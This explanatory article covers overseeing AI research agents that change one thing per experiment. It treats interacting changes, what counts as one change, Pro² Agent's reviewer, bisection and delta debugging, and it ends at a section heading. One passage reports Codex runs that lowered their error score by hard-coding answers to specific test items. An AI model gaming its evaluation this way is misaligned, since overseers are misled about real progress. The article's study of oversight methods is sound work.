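# Overseeing an agent one change at a time when improvements interact

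## How an agent works under a single-change rule

A single-change rule requires an AI agent to change one thing per experiment, and to keep or undo that change before trying the next. An agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run programs and read the results, then decides what to do next, often for hours with nobody watching. People often impose the rule when they set an agent to improve software, a machine-learning model or the agent's own tools, because it makes long unattended work easier to check afterwards. The idea comes from laboratory practice, where an experimenter varies one factor and holds the others constant. A known weakness of the rule is that some improvements work only together, so an agent that tries each one alone will discard them.

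### One pass of the loop

The best-known example of the work this rule governs is autoresearch, a small open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. Its agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy (2026) lists three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and nobody changes it. The second contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop, and is the only file the agent edits. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes.

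Every experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and produces one score, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The fixed time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent has changed, and allows about twelve an hour, or a hundred a night. The agent must not be able to edit the evaluator, because it could then lower the score without improving the model. The instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, allow changes to the architecture, optimizer, batch size and schedules, but not to the time budget, data loader, amount of text evaluated or scoring function.

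A version of *autoresearch* adapted to Apple computers sets out the order of work in detail. The agent first runs the script unmodified to get a baseline score. After that, each pass goes like this:

1. The agent checks which version of the code it is on. This is the incumbent, the best version so far.
2. It edits the training file to try an idea. The edited version is the candidate.
3. It commits the edit, which means that it saves a snapshot in git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files and can restore any of them.
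4. It runs the training and reads the score. If the run crashes, it looks at the error and attempts a repair, and after a few failed attempts it gives up.
5. It writes a line in a log with the score, the memory used, a short description and a verdict: keep, discard or crash.
6. If it keeps the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If not, the agent resets the code to where it was.

A sample log in the same instructions shows this keep-or-revert loop. Raising one of the learning rates lowers the score from a baseline of 1.859 to 1.840, so the agent keeps the change. Switching to a different activation function gives 1.870, so the agent discards it. Doubling the model's width exhausts the memory and crashes the run. The next experiment starts from the 1.840 version, without either of the last two changes.

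Real gains are smaller than that. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used autoresearch as a testbed. It reports that autoresearch's model has about 50 million parameters and a starting score of about 0.991, and that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than a hundred trials. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a longer run found 20 improvements in roughly 700 experiments over two days.

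The agent can consider code complexity and speed as well as the score when deciding whether to keep a change. Under the Apple version's instructions, an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds twenty lines of awkward code, but certainly is if it comes from deleting code. The agent may also accept a slightly worse score for a large gain in speed.

The loop is not specific to training models. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. The score was the time taken on a benchmark, and 974 existing unit tests checked for edits that broke something. About 120 experiments produced 93 commits and a 53% improvement.

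### One candidate is not one idea

The loop compares one candidate with one incumbent but doesn't limit how much they can differ. An agent could change the optimizer, network depth and batch size in a single edit, get one score back, and keep all three changes or none. The Apple instructions ask for "an experimental idea" on each pass, which suggests one change at a time, but they also advise an agent that has run out of ideas to try combining earlier near-misses.

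Many automated searches change several things at once. One method that Ferreira and colleagues ran on the autoresearch task was CMA-ES, a standard optimization algorithm that draws values for all of the model's settings together at every trial. In one round, *HarnessX* (2026), a system that revises the tools and prompts around an agent, accepted a new tool, an addition to the prompt and a configuration change as one package, which produced the largest single-round gain of the run.

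"One idea per candidate" is thus a further restriction, and some users add it. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, put "one idea per experiment" at the top of the instructions for agents building a program to recognise Quran verses in speech transcripts. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an agent redesign an image-recognition model over ten weeks and about a hundred experiments, each testing a "single-variable hypothesis". *Pro² Agent* (2026) enforces the restriction in software. The system inspects each edit and rejects any that introduces a second variable, unless the first cannot work without it.

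An agent can change only one variable per experiment and still run several experiments at once. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and lets its agent run independent experiments in parallel, one on each graphics processor. Safdar and Saadeldin, however, required the agent to run experiments one at a time, arguing that parallel runs dilute the causal signal from each change.

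### Why an overseer wants the rule

The overseer is whoever sets the rule or has to answer for what the agent did. The usual argument for the rule is that if a candidate differs from the incumbent in one respect and scores better, only that change can be credited. Zimmer and colleagues write, "If two things change and the metric improves, you cannot know which helped." They adopted the rule after watching their agent follow a successful experiment with one that combined the success and a new idea. (Such a combination is a problem only if the agent compares it with the old baseline. The loop updates its incumbent after every win so that the next comparison measures the new idea alone.) Software Mansion's *Autoresearch*, a guide for working programmers, gives the same reason. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that an agent that changes a method,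 a dataset and a setting together and credits its method with the result has only observed a difference. It adds that few research agents check whether something else could explain the differences they find.

Even so, "one possible cause" is a slight exaggeration, because the single-change rule removes only the rival explanations that lie in the edit itself. Chance is always another possible cause. The Apple instructions warn that training speed varies by 3 to 5% between identical runs and tell the agent to repeat marginal cases. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which presents a tool for experiments on AI agents, points out that the company serving a model may alter it during the experiments. The tool repeats each run and can shuffle the order so that such an alteration does not affect only one condition.

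Another reason is that a mistake can be undone on its own. This matters for changes that have already been accepted, since any keep-or-revert loop can discard a losing candidate, however many ideas it contains. Suppose an accepted change turns out a week later to leak memory. If its commit contains one idea, the overseer can revert it without losing other work, as long as no later changes depend on it. With three ideas in the commit, the overseer has to give up two good ones or separate the ideas by hand. Safdar and Saadeldin kept one commit per accepted hypothesis and list clean rollback among the things that worked, along with the compact record the commits provided.

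A single-change rule can also make the agent's edits easier to review. Karpathy says he confines the agent to one file to keep "diffs reviewable", a diff being the list of lines that an edit adds and removes. An edit with one purpose is usually short, and a reader can check whether it matches its description. However, a single idea can still take three hundred lines, and a two-line edit can contain more than one idea.

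Readable edits also help only if somebody reads them. In the first study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, all six runs followed the one-idea rule and left one commit per experiment. In the three runs by OpenAI's Codex, Codex lowered its error largely by writing the answers to particular test items into the program, between 19 and 41 verse numbers per run. The loop kept those edits because the score improved. The score was misleading even though the cause of each gain was on record and each edit could have been reversed.

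### When two changes interact

All of this assumes that a change has an effect of its own, one that an experimenter can measure now and rely on later. Often it does not. Take two possible changes, A and B, and a score where higher is better. There are four versions of the program to consider:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 100 | 97 |
| **With A** | 98 | 106 |

The incumbent, which has neither change, scores 100. Adding A alone lowers the score by 2 points, and adding B alone lowers it by 3. The version with both scores 106, whereas it would score 95 if the two effects simply added up.

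The interaction is the gap between what the pair does and what the separate effects predict. To calculate it, take the score with both changes, subtract the score with each one alone, and add back the baseline:

interaction = 106 − 98 − 97 + 100 = 11

(Some textbooks halve this figure, which doesn't change its sign or meaning.) An interaction of zero means each change is worth the same with or without the other. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* gives an everyday example from work on agents, in which a file of stored memories may affect one model differently from another.

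The main effect of a change is the average difference it makes with and without the other change. Without B, change A takes the score from 100 to 98, a loss of 2. With B, it takes the score from 97 to 106, a gain of 9. The main effect of A is the average of −2 and +9, which is +3.5. Change B makes a difference of −3 without A and +8 with A, so its main effect is +2.5. Each change lowers the score alone and raises it when the other is present, so the interaction is sign-changing.

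Under the single-change rule, the agent tries A, gets 98, and reverts. It then tries B, gets 97, and reverts. It never tests the two together, and the incumbent stays at 100. Both changes have positive main effects, but the agent followed its instructions correctly in rejecting them, because the loop measures each change's effect on the current incumbent rather than its main effect.

The version at 100 is a local optimum, meaning that no single permitted change improves it, although a better version exists further away. The agent gets stuck there because of the rule about what it may propose. In the looser loop, with the same program and scores, an agent that follows the advice to combine near-misses could put A and B into one candidate, score 106 and keep it.

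Interactions can also be negative. Suppose that A alone scores 103, B alone 105, and both together 101, an interaction of −7. An agent that tries A first will keep it, test B on top of it, see the score fall from 103 to 101, and reject B, stopping at 103. If it had started with B, it would have stopped at 105. The rule keeps the bad combination out of the program, but the final score depends on which change the agent tries first.

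The agent doesn't learn in either example that the two changes interact. Calculating the interaction takes all four cells of the table, and a baseline plus two single-change trials fill only three. The missing cell is A and B together if the agent rejected A before testing B, and B alone if it kept A. The sample log from the Apple instructions is also missing a cell. The new activation function did badly at the higher learning rate, but the log doesn't show how it would have done at the old one.

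Sometimes the result of combining two changes can be predicted from the results of each alone. Zimmer and colleagues let their agent modify an optimizer for training language models, one variable at a time, and it found two improvements. A normalization step cut the model's prediction error by about 3%, and weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small, cut it by about 2%. The agent then ran all four combinations, and the two changes together cut the error by about 5%. With the baseline error set at 100, the interaction is 95 − 97 − 98 + 100 = 0, to the nearest point. In a case like this, the rule only slows the agent down, because the agent reaches the best of the four versions whichever change it tries first.

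Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment left them more worried. They write that their loop amounts to greedy hill-climbing, a search that accepts any improvement and rejects any step that makes the result worse, and that it rules out "combining two individually failed ideas that might jointly succeed". Agents do get stuck. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at quite different scores, and that much more computing does not close the gap. Interactions may not be the whole explanation, though. Papailiopoulos found that it helped to keep the accumulated files but give the agent a fresh conversation, so some of the trouble may lie in the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation rather than in the program it is trying to improve.

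How much does a single-change rule limit an agent in practice? Is there another way for an overseer to know what caused each result, undo each change separately and read each edit easily, while still letting the agent reach the version at 106?

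## Deciding what counts as one change

How much a single-change rule restricts an agent depends on what counts as a single change, and most versions of the rule leave that open. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to title every log entry with "the single variable changed", yet several titles in their published record list two variables. In one experiment, the agent switched off both Mixup and CutMix, two separate ways of blending training images. In another, it introduced grouped attention and made the network deeper.

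A researcher might reasonably call two modifications tested together one idea, but the combined result is hard to interpret. Removing Mixup and CutMix raised accuracy by 0.68 points, but that figure doesn't show how much each removal contributed. Grouped attention plus extra depth lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, so the agent discarded both, although one may have helped while the other hurt. The agent later tried grouped attention again, apparently without the extra depth, and accuracy fell by 0.20 points, but the incumbent had changed by then.

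### Four possible units

An edited line or setting is the easiest unit to enforce, because software can count it, but it is often too small. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, describe a program that looks up its default backend in a dictionary when it starts. One edit replaces the dictionary's "local" entry with "sqlite", and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". With only one of these edits made, the program looks for a name that isn't in the dictionary and crashes.

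Applying only part of a change often breaks the code. Jiang and colleagues took 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python projects and split each into its separate blocks of edited lines. When they applied the blocks one at a time, 37.4% of the sequences included at least one version that would not run. Splitting by file reduced this to 27.5%. Changing an interface causes the same problem on a larger scale. According to a testing note from Google, a new argument type in a public method may require edits to dozens of files at once.

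Counting settings is also a poor way to measure how much has changed. In Safdar and Saadeldin's first phase, one setting added a feedforward layer to the attention blocks and produced 21.4 of the eventual 26.9 points of improvement. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's edits to its own notes and tools from edits to its control flow or model weights. Edits to control flow or weights can affect more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse, even when they take only a few lines.

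A commit is a natural unit for undoing work, but it may contain several unrelated changes. According to *Atomizer* (2026), which presents a tool for separating mixed commits, earlier studies found that 11% to 40% of commits in real projects combine unrelated concerns. A single change can also span many commits. According to O'Reilly's *Large-Scale Changes*, Google's engineers long ago stopped making sweeping changes in one step because running all the affected tests and keeping every file up to date became too difficult. Some users of autoresearch regroup the commits afterwards. Under the instructions in SkillsMP's *autoresearch-finalize*, the agent sorts the commits it kept into one branch per logical change, and merges two groups if one depends tightly on code in the other.

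Maintainers of large projects tend to define a single change by its purpose. In the Linux kernel documentation, *Submitting patches* calls for one logical change per patch, even if that change touches many files. *Posting patches* also warns against splitting changes too finely, citing a developer who submitted edits to a single file as 500 separate patches.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a mechanism, one way of changing how a model computes or learns. This unit fails when a mechanism needs other settings to change with it. Suppose an agent replaces a model's backbone, the main network that the other parts depend on, but keeps the learning rate that suited the old one. If the score falls, the new backbone may be worse, or it may only need a different learning rate.

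Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tested a new model design and a new learning rate separately. It first reorganised its model from three stages into four, which gained 0.15 points, and then tried a different learning rate, which lost 0.27. This order worked because the four-stage design improved the score at the old learning rate. If the design had needed a new rate to do better, the agent would have discarded it before trying one.

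A hypothesis is more flexible, because the agent can include whatever it needs to test its claim, but it risks being as broad as the agent likes. On a breast cancer screening task, *Pro² Agent* diagnosed two problems: shrinking the scans lost small lesions, and very few scans showed cancer. Its first hypothesis combined larger images, a particular backbone, and focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight in training. The validation score rose from 0.258 to 0.351, but the experiment could not separate the effect of keeping the detail from that of handling the imbalance.

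### How Pro² Agent applies the rule

That bundle is surprising because Pro² Agent, from Google and Johns Hopkins University, has one of the more explicit single-change rules. In its exploration phase, each hypothesis includes a suspected problem, a proposed solution, a minimal code edit and the expected gain. One agent writes the edit on a separate git branch. Before any full training run, a reviewer agent checks that the edit changes only one variable. If the edit fails, the reviewer either sends it back for revision or tells the system to fall back. The system keeps a candidate only if the measured gain is at least as large as expected.

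The reviewer allows a second change if it is "necessary", and the paper's examples are a new batch size or learning rate for a different backbone. This is a sensible exception, but "necessary" could mean several things:

- The program won't run without the second edit, as with the dictionary and the default backend.
- The program runs, but the comparison is unfair, as with a new backbone at the old learning rate.
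- The comparison is fair, but the candidate loses without the second edit.

If the reviewer accepts the last meaning, the rule restricts little, because an agent that believes any two edits work well together can call them necessary to each other. The paper's examples fit the middle meaning. The reviewer decides which meaning applies, and it runs on the same language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the agent that wrote the code.

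In its later engineering phase, *Pro² Agent* switches to a rule that limits what the agent can change rather than how many changes it makes. The agent may vary learning-rate schedules, batch sizes, weight decay and the weights used to combine models, but the reviewer rejects any edit to the model architecture, the algorithm or the data representation. The reviewer compares each candidate with the version that started the phase, so forbidden edits can't be introduced gradually. An overseer therefore knows that the tested design is intact, but not necessarily which setting improved the score.

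Other systems rely on instructions instead of a reviewer. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, the coding agent receives a fixed idea and must not add features or tidy up code beyond what the idea requires.

Pro² Agent reached medal level in 70.7% of 75 Kaggle data-science competitions with a 24-hour budget, and in 76.0% with 48 hours. These results show that an agent can do strong work under a single-variable rule that allows exceptions. They don't show that the rule helped, because none of the paper's ablations removes the isolation check. The ablations remove or weaken the system's record of suspected problems, which cuts the medal rate on a set of 22 tasks from 89.4% to as low as 56.1%.

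The case studies also raise doubts about how strict the check is. After the breast cancer bundle, the agent tried a larger backbone and doubled the training time in one hypothesis, and the score collapsed to 0.044. The paper attributes the collapse to instability in the larger model, which is plausible, but the score alone cannot rule out the longer training as the cause.

### The same changes can interact or not

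Whether two changes interact depends partly on how the experimenter measures the result and describes the changes, so it is hard to define one change as anything that doesn't interact with the rest of the system.

Take the scale of the score first. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run. Change A halves the running time, and change B cuts it by 40%. The program takes 50 seconds with A, 60 with B and 30 with both. In seconds, the interaction is:

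30 − 50 − 60 + 100 = 20

The pair saves 20 seconds less than the separate savings would suggest. But each change cuts the same percentage with or without the other, and taking logarithms (here to base 10) turns multiplication into addition:

1.477 − 1.699 − 1.778 + 2.000 = 0

An interaction between changes to a program can disappear when the same running times are expressed on a different scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows the same effect with 1,000 simulated data points in which two variables multiply each other's effects. A standard regression finds a significant interaction in the raw outcome but not in its logarithm.

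The sign of an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. Adding the separate increases to the baseline risk predicts 30.9, so the combination looks worse than expected (though the difference was not statistically significant), but multiplying the two risk ratios predicts 221.3, so it looks much better than expected.

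This affects how an overseer should set a minimum gain. In the running-time example, B saves 40 seconds on the original program but only 20 once A is in place. If the minimum is 30 seconds, the agent will keep B if it tries B first but reject it if it tries A first. If the minimum is 30% of the current running time, the agent will keep both changes in either order.

However, rescaling the score cannot remove an interaction in which a change's effect switches sign. In the earlier example, A lowered the score without B and raised it with B. A will still lower the score in one case and raise it in the other under any rescaling that keeps better scores above worse ones, so its effect will still depend on B.

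A different description of the changes themselves can sometimes remove it. Suppose a model trains best when its learning rate rises in proportion to its batch size, the number of examples it processes before each update. In this invented example, doubling the batch size is worth 2 points if the ratio stays right, and a ratio that is off by a factor of two costs 5:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Ratio, relative to the incumbent | Score |
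|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 512 | 0.1 | ½ | 97 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 2 | 95 |
| 512 | 0.2 | 1 | 102 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 2 | 97 |

If the agent treats batch size and learning rate as two separate settings, doubling either one alone lowers the model's score from 100, to 97 in one case and 95 in the other, while doubling both raises it to 102. The interaction is 102 − 97 − 95 + 100 = 10. An agent that changes one setting at a time and keeps only improvements stays at 100.

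The agent could instead set the batch size and the ratio, with the program calculating the learning rate. Doubling the batch size then raises the score from 100 to 102, so the version that scores 102 is now one change away. Doubling the ratio lowers the score by 5 points at either batch size, so the interaction is 97 − 102 − 95 + 100 = 0.

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent made a similar move when it raised the width ratio of some feedforward layers from 4 to 6 and cut the number of blocks from three to two. Since 4 × 3 and 6 × 2 are both 12, the agent was trading depth for width at roughly constant size, and the authors list the experiment among their comparisons at a fixed parameter count. Changing only the width would have made the model bigger as well. (The trade lost 0.10 points.)

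There is usually no reason to expect the settings in a configuration file to act independently, and combinations of them may be easier to interpret. Berrington de González and Cox make the same point about experiments with two numerical factors. But an agent that is free to define combined settings could invent one that switches on ten unrelated edits and call it one variable. A combined setting should have a meaning that the agent can state before it sees the result, such as "batch size at a constant ratio".

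### A test for one change

If an overseer defines one change too narrowly, the agent cannot change an interface, replace a backbone or adjust two settings that belong together. If the definition is too broad, the agent can bundle everything it plans to try and still follow the rule, and the overseer learns only whether the bundle as a whole improved the result.

Tests based on how a change is described catch some bundles. According to Linux kernel documentation, patches should be "amenable to a one-line description". In one variant of Karpathy's loop, the agent must split any change whose description needs the word "and". Safdar and Saadeldin's agent would have passed that test because the titles of its double changes used a plus sign instead. The dictionary and default backend might fail it, even though splitting them breaks the program.

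Checking that each version runs is more reliable, but an agent can satisfy that check by submitting all its work as one commit. Jiang and colleagues' tool avoids this by starting with small groups of edits. A language model groups the edits by purpose, and the tool applies the groups in order, checking after each one that the project's tests still load. If a check fails, the tool tries another order, then has the model regroup the edits, and merges neighbouring groups only as a last resort. Every version of all 131 patches passed the check. The tool produced a median of eight commits per patch and took under five minutes per patch on average.

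The same approach gives a workable test for a single-change rule:

1. Before the run, the agent writes one sentence stating what it expects to improve and by what means.
2. For each edit, the reviewer considers the candidate without it. If the rest would still run and fairly test the sentence, that edit is a separate change and needs its own experiment.
3. If an edit stays because the program breaks without it, the reviewer confirms this by running the program.
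4. If an edit stays because the comparison would be unfair without it, it must be on a short list that the overseer wrote in advance, such as the learning rate and batch size after a change of architecture. The incumbent gets the same number of tuning attempts as the candidate.

Under this test, the dictionary entry and the default backend are one change, and so are a new backbone and its learning rate. Mixup and CutMix are two changes. In the breast cancer experiment, focal loss needs its own run, because the effect of larger images on lost lesions can be tested without it. The pair that scored 106 together in the earlier example is also two changes, since each can run and be tested fairly on its own. An agent that wants to try them together has to declare a coupled change.

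## Tracing a fault to a change, or to a pair of changes

When each change has its own commit, many faults are easy to trace to the change that caused them. A fault that occurs only when two changes are combined is harder to trace. A faulty change is also harder to undo if later work depends on it.

### How bisection works

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 accepted changes, one after another. The program worked at version 0, before any of them, and crashes at version 1,000. Bisection finds the change that brought in the crash by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range that is left:

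1. Test version 500. If it crashes, the change is somewhere in 1 to 500. If it works, the change is in 501 to 1,000.
2. Test the midpoint of the remaining range and discard half of it again.
3. Stop when a working version and a crashing version are next to each other. The change between them is the answer.

Ten halvings narrow 1,024 changes to one, so searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests. If change 700 introduced the crash, the search could test versions 500, 750, 625, 687, 718, 702, 694, 698, 700 and 699. Git has a built-in command that chooses the midpoints. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Couder (2009) recommends it to users as well as developers. An agent's history is often much shorter. The two-day autoresearch run described earlier kept about 20 changes, which bisection could search in at most five tests.

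The method assumes that every version can be tested, that the test is reliable, and that the history goes from good to bad only once. If a version will not build, the user can pass over it with Git's "skip" command, but if the fault lies among skipped versions, the search can only narrow it to a range of versions.

The test also has to give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a program may take at most 110 seconds. It originally took 100, and each of 20 changes added one second. Bisection ends at the eleventh change because that is the first to exceed the limit, although it added no more time than any of the others.

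### A fault that needs two changes

Suppose that changes 300 and 700 are harmless on their own, but the program crashes when it contains both. Versions 0 to 299 have neither change, versions 300 to 699 have only the earlier one, and every version from 700 on has both. The history still goes from good to bad once, so all three assumptions hold. Bisection works as designed and ends at change 700.

The overseer will probably check this by undoing change 700, and the crash will disappear. Undoing change 300 would also have stopped the crash, but the result doesn't show that.

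Bisection can identify the wrong change when the mistake is in an earlier change and a later one exposes it. Sukkerd, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Regression Failures through Test-Passing and Test-Failing Code Changes*, give an example in which one edit makes a function return 3.14 instead of the full value of π. No test fails, because nothing calls the function. Another edit then makes the area calculation call it, and a test fails. If an agent had made these edits as changes 300 and 700, bisection would identify change 700, even though the new call is correct. Undoing the call would make the test pass but leave the wrong value for the next change that uses it.

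One extra test can often reveal that a second change is involved. The overseer applies change 700 to version 0. If the program crashes, change 700 is enough by itself. If the program runs correctly, an earlier change, from 1 to 699, is also necessary, and a second bisection can find it by adding change 700 to each midpoint. Here the second search ends at change 300 after about ten more tests. This method works only if change 700 can be applied to old versions, which may not be possible if it edits code that did not exist yet.

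Large software companies mostly look for one culprit. Google keeps its code on a single branch, so its commits have a fixed order and engineers can attribute a test failure to a single commit, according to *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Dorward, Johnston and colleagues, 2021). That commit turned the test from passing to failing, but the mistake isn't necessarily in it.

### Masked faults and clean merges

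A later change can also hide a fault. Suppose change 200 introduces a crash, change 400 stops calling the faulty code, and change 600 starts calling it again. The program works up to version 199, crashes from 200 to 399, works from 400 to 599, and crashes from 600 on. Bisection over all 1,000 changes first tests version 500, which works, and ends at change 600. If the overseer had started from version 700 instead, bisection would have first tested version 350, which crashes, and ended at change 200.

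Bisection always finds a place where a working version is followed by a broken one, but if there are several such places, which one it finds depends on where the midpoints fall. An overseer can avoid this problem by testing every version in order. With a five-minute test, that takes under two hours for 20 accepted changes, but more than three days for 1,000.

Merges cause a different problem. Suppose one branch changes a timeout function from seconds to milliseconds and corrects every existing call. Meanwhile, another branch adds a call in a different file that passes 30, intended as seconds. Each branch passes its tests. Git merges them without reporting a conflict because they edited different lines, and the merged program times out after 30 milliseconds. Bisection ends at the merge commit, which may contain no edits of its own.

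Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, calls this interference and reports that it is frequent when developers merge parallel work. An agent that runs experiments side by side and merges the winners can have the same problem, even if each experiment changed only one thing. The overseer can reapply one branch's commits on top of the other's and bisect that sequence, but the search will end at either the new unit or the new call, depending on which branch's commits come first.

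### When the test is unreliable

Bisection can easily fail if the test sometimes passes on a broken version. Suppose the crash appears in only 80% of runs. The search for change 700 above tested four broken versions (750, 718, 702 and 700), and the chance that all four crash is 0.8⁴, or 41%. After one false pass, the search moves into the wrong half and never returns. Running each version up to three times, and counting any crash as a failure, raises the chance of success to 97% but can triple the number of runs.

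*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach that Google developed and that takes less computing. After each test, it updates a probability for every change instead of discarding half of the candidates. Suppose the culprit is equally likely to be in either half, and the midpoint version passes the unreliable test above. That pass would have had a 20% chance if the culprit were in the earlier half, but would have been certain if it were in the later half, because the midpoint version would then be good. The probability of the earlier half therefore falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%, and the search can still come back to it. The starting probabilities can also reflect which changes look most likely to contain a bug. In a study of more than 13,000 test breakages at Google, this method located the faulty commits more accurately than traditional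 bisection.

Results from the Linux kernel are much worse. Google's Syzbot runs automatically generated test programs against the kernel, and when one causes a crash, it tries to find the responsible commit. It steps back through the major releases until the crash disappears, then bisects between that release and the next. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked Syzbot's results for 1,070 bugs and found that only a third were correct. More than 80% of the failures came from crashes that did not recur reliably and from confusing one bug with another.

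Gu and colleagues took the correct answer from the developers' notes on which commit each patch fixes. Where a note listed several commits, they used the latest, because the bug could not be triggered until that commit was in place. By this standard, blaming change 700 would count as correct, so even the third of results counted as correct may include cases where an earlier change was partly to blame.

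*Meerkat* (Bursey, Sendner and colleagues, 2026) describes how these searches go wrong. In one case, Syzbot was tracing a file-system bug back from Linux 6.3 when an unrelated crash appeared in version 5.17. Syzbot treated the crash as the same bug and followed other crashes back to version 4.19. In another case, the test program triggered the bug by making the kernel's 20th memory allocation fail. An unrelated merge had removed one allocation, so in older versions the program should have targeted the 21st. The bug was present in those versions, but the test didn't trigger it, so the search ended at the merge.

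Bursey and colleagues' tool ignores crashes that differ from the original, tries every available test program, and adapts them to older kernel versions. On 150 bugs it found the right commit 58% of the time, against 35% for Syzbot's method with the same computing resources. They think this is close to the practical limit for the kernel. A project with fast, repeatable unit tests should do considerably better. But machine-learning scores vary between runs, so an overseer who bisects a small loss in accuracy will face the same problem as someone bisecting a kernel bug.

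### Searching through combinations

Delta debugging is a family of methods that test combinations of changes, including combinations that never existed as versions. Zeller developed it for programs that worked yesterday and fail today. It starts with a program that works with none of the changes and fails with all of them. With *n* changes there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 256 for eight changes and over a million for twenty, so the method tests only some of them.

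Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, present a version called ddmin. Given a failing set of changes, it tries to find a smaller set that still fails:

1. Split the set into two parts and test each part alone. If one fails, continue with that part only.
2. If neither fails, test the complement of each part, meaning everything in the set except that part. If a complement fails, discard the part and continue with the rest. (With only two parts, each is the other's complement, so this adds no new tests.)
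3. If no complement fails either, split the set into twice as many parts and try again.
4. Stop when every part is a single change and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

The table shows how the method would run on eight changes when the program fails only if changes 3 and 6 are both applied. The method saves earlier results, so the table leaves out repeated tests.

| Test | Changes applied | Result |
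|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works |
| 3 | 1, 2 | works |
| 4 | 3, 4 | works |
| 5 | 5, 6 | works |
| 6 | 7, 8 | works |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | works |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | fails, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | all work |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | works |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | fails, so discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | fails, so discard 5 |

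The answer is the pair, after 16 tests. Bisection would have taken three tests and returned only change 6.

Zeller's 1999 algorithm finds the same pair in seven tests. When each half of the changes works alone, the algorithm infers that the failure needs at least one change from each half. It keeps changes 5 to 8 in place while it searches 1 to 4 and finds change 3, then keeps 1 to 4 in place while it searches 5 to 8 for the other. The result is guaranteed to be minimal only if adding changes to a failing set never makes it pass, the failure has only one independent cause, and every combination can be tested.

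The result of ddmin is *1-minimal*, which means that removing any single change from it makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest failing set, because removing two changes at once might leave a smaller set that still fails. The program from the previous section crashes at startup if it has only one of two edits, one to a dictionary and the other to a default setting. Suppose these are changes 1 and 3, while changes 2 and 4 jointly cause a wrong answer. Splitting the four into 1–2 and 3–4 separates the startup edits, so the program won't start with either half. Removing 1 or 3 alone also stops the program from starting, and removing 2 or 4 fixes the wrong answer. The method therefore returns all four changes, although 2 and 4 would be enough. It would have found that pair if it had kept the startup edits together.

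In the worst case, ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests, which is 88 for eight changes and about a million for 1,000. In the best case, where one change is responsible and every combination containing it fails, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, or about 20 for 1,000 changes. Zeller and Hildebrandt consider the worst case unlikely in practice. They used ddmin to shorten a 755-character program that crashed a compiler, which could have taken about 572,000 tests. It reached 188 characters after two tests and the final 77 after another 731, partly because removing code usually leaves something that isn't a valid program.

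The best-known case involves the GNU debugger, GDB. After an upgrade from version 4.16 to 4.17, it stopped working properly with a graphical front end that Zeller had helped to write. The two versions differed by 178,000 lines, and Zeller had no commit history to bisect, so he split the difference into 8,721 separate edits. Testing each edit alone would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests and 48 hours, and most of the first 457 tests were inconclusive because the combination of edits would not build or run.

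Grouping edits by directory, file and shared names cut this to 289 tests and 20 hours. Zeller (2001) reports in *Automated Debugging* that an improved version needed 97 tests, or about six and a half hours on a faster computer. All of these runs ended at the same line, where GDB had changed the word "arguments" to "argument list" in a message, and the front end could not read the new wording.

Only one edit caused that failure, so the case shows that the search can handle a very large number of changes, but not how well it finds pairs. It also shows that the search depends heavily on whether changes can be combined freely. In another of Zeller's cases, the project did have a history, with 344 edits in order. When he told the program to assume that each edit required all the earlier ones, it found the fault in 12 tests instead of 31. But under that assumption it can test only the versions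 that bisection would, so it could not have separated change 300 from change 700. Where the work allows, an agent can make pairs easier to find by writing commits that still run without the earlier ones.

### How common such faults are

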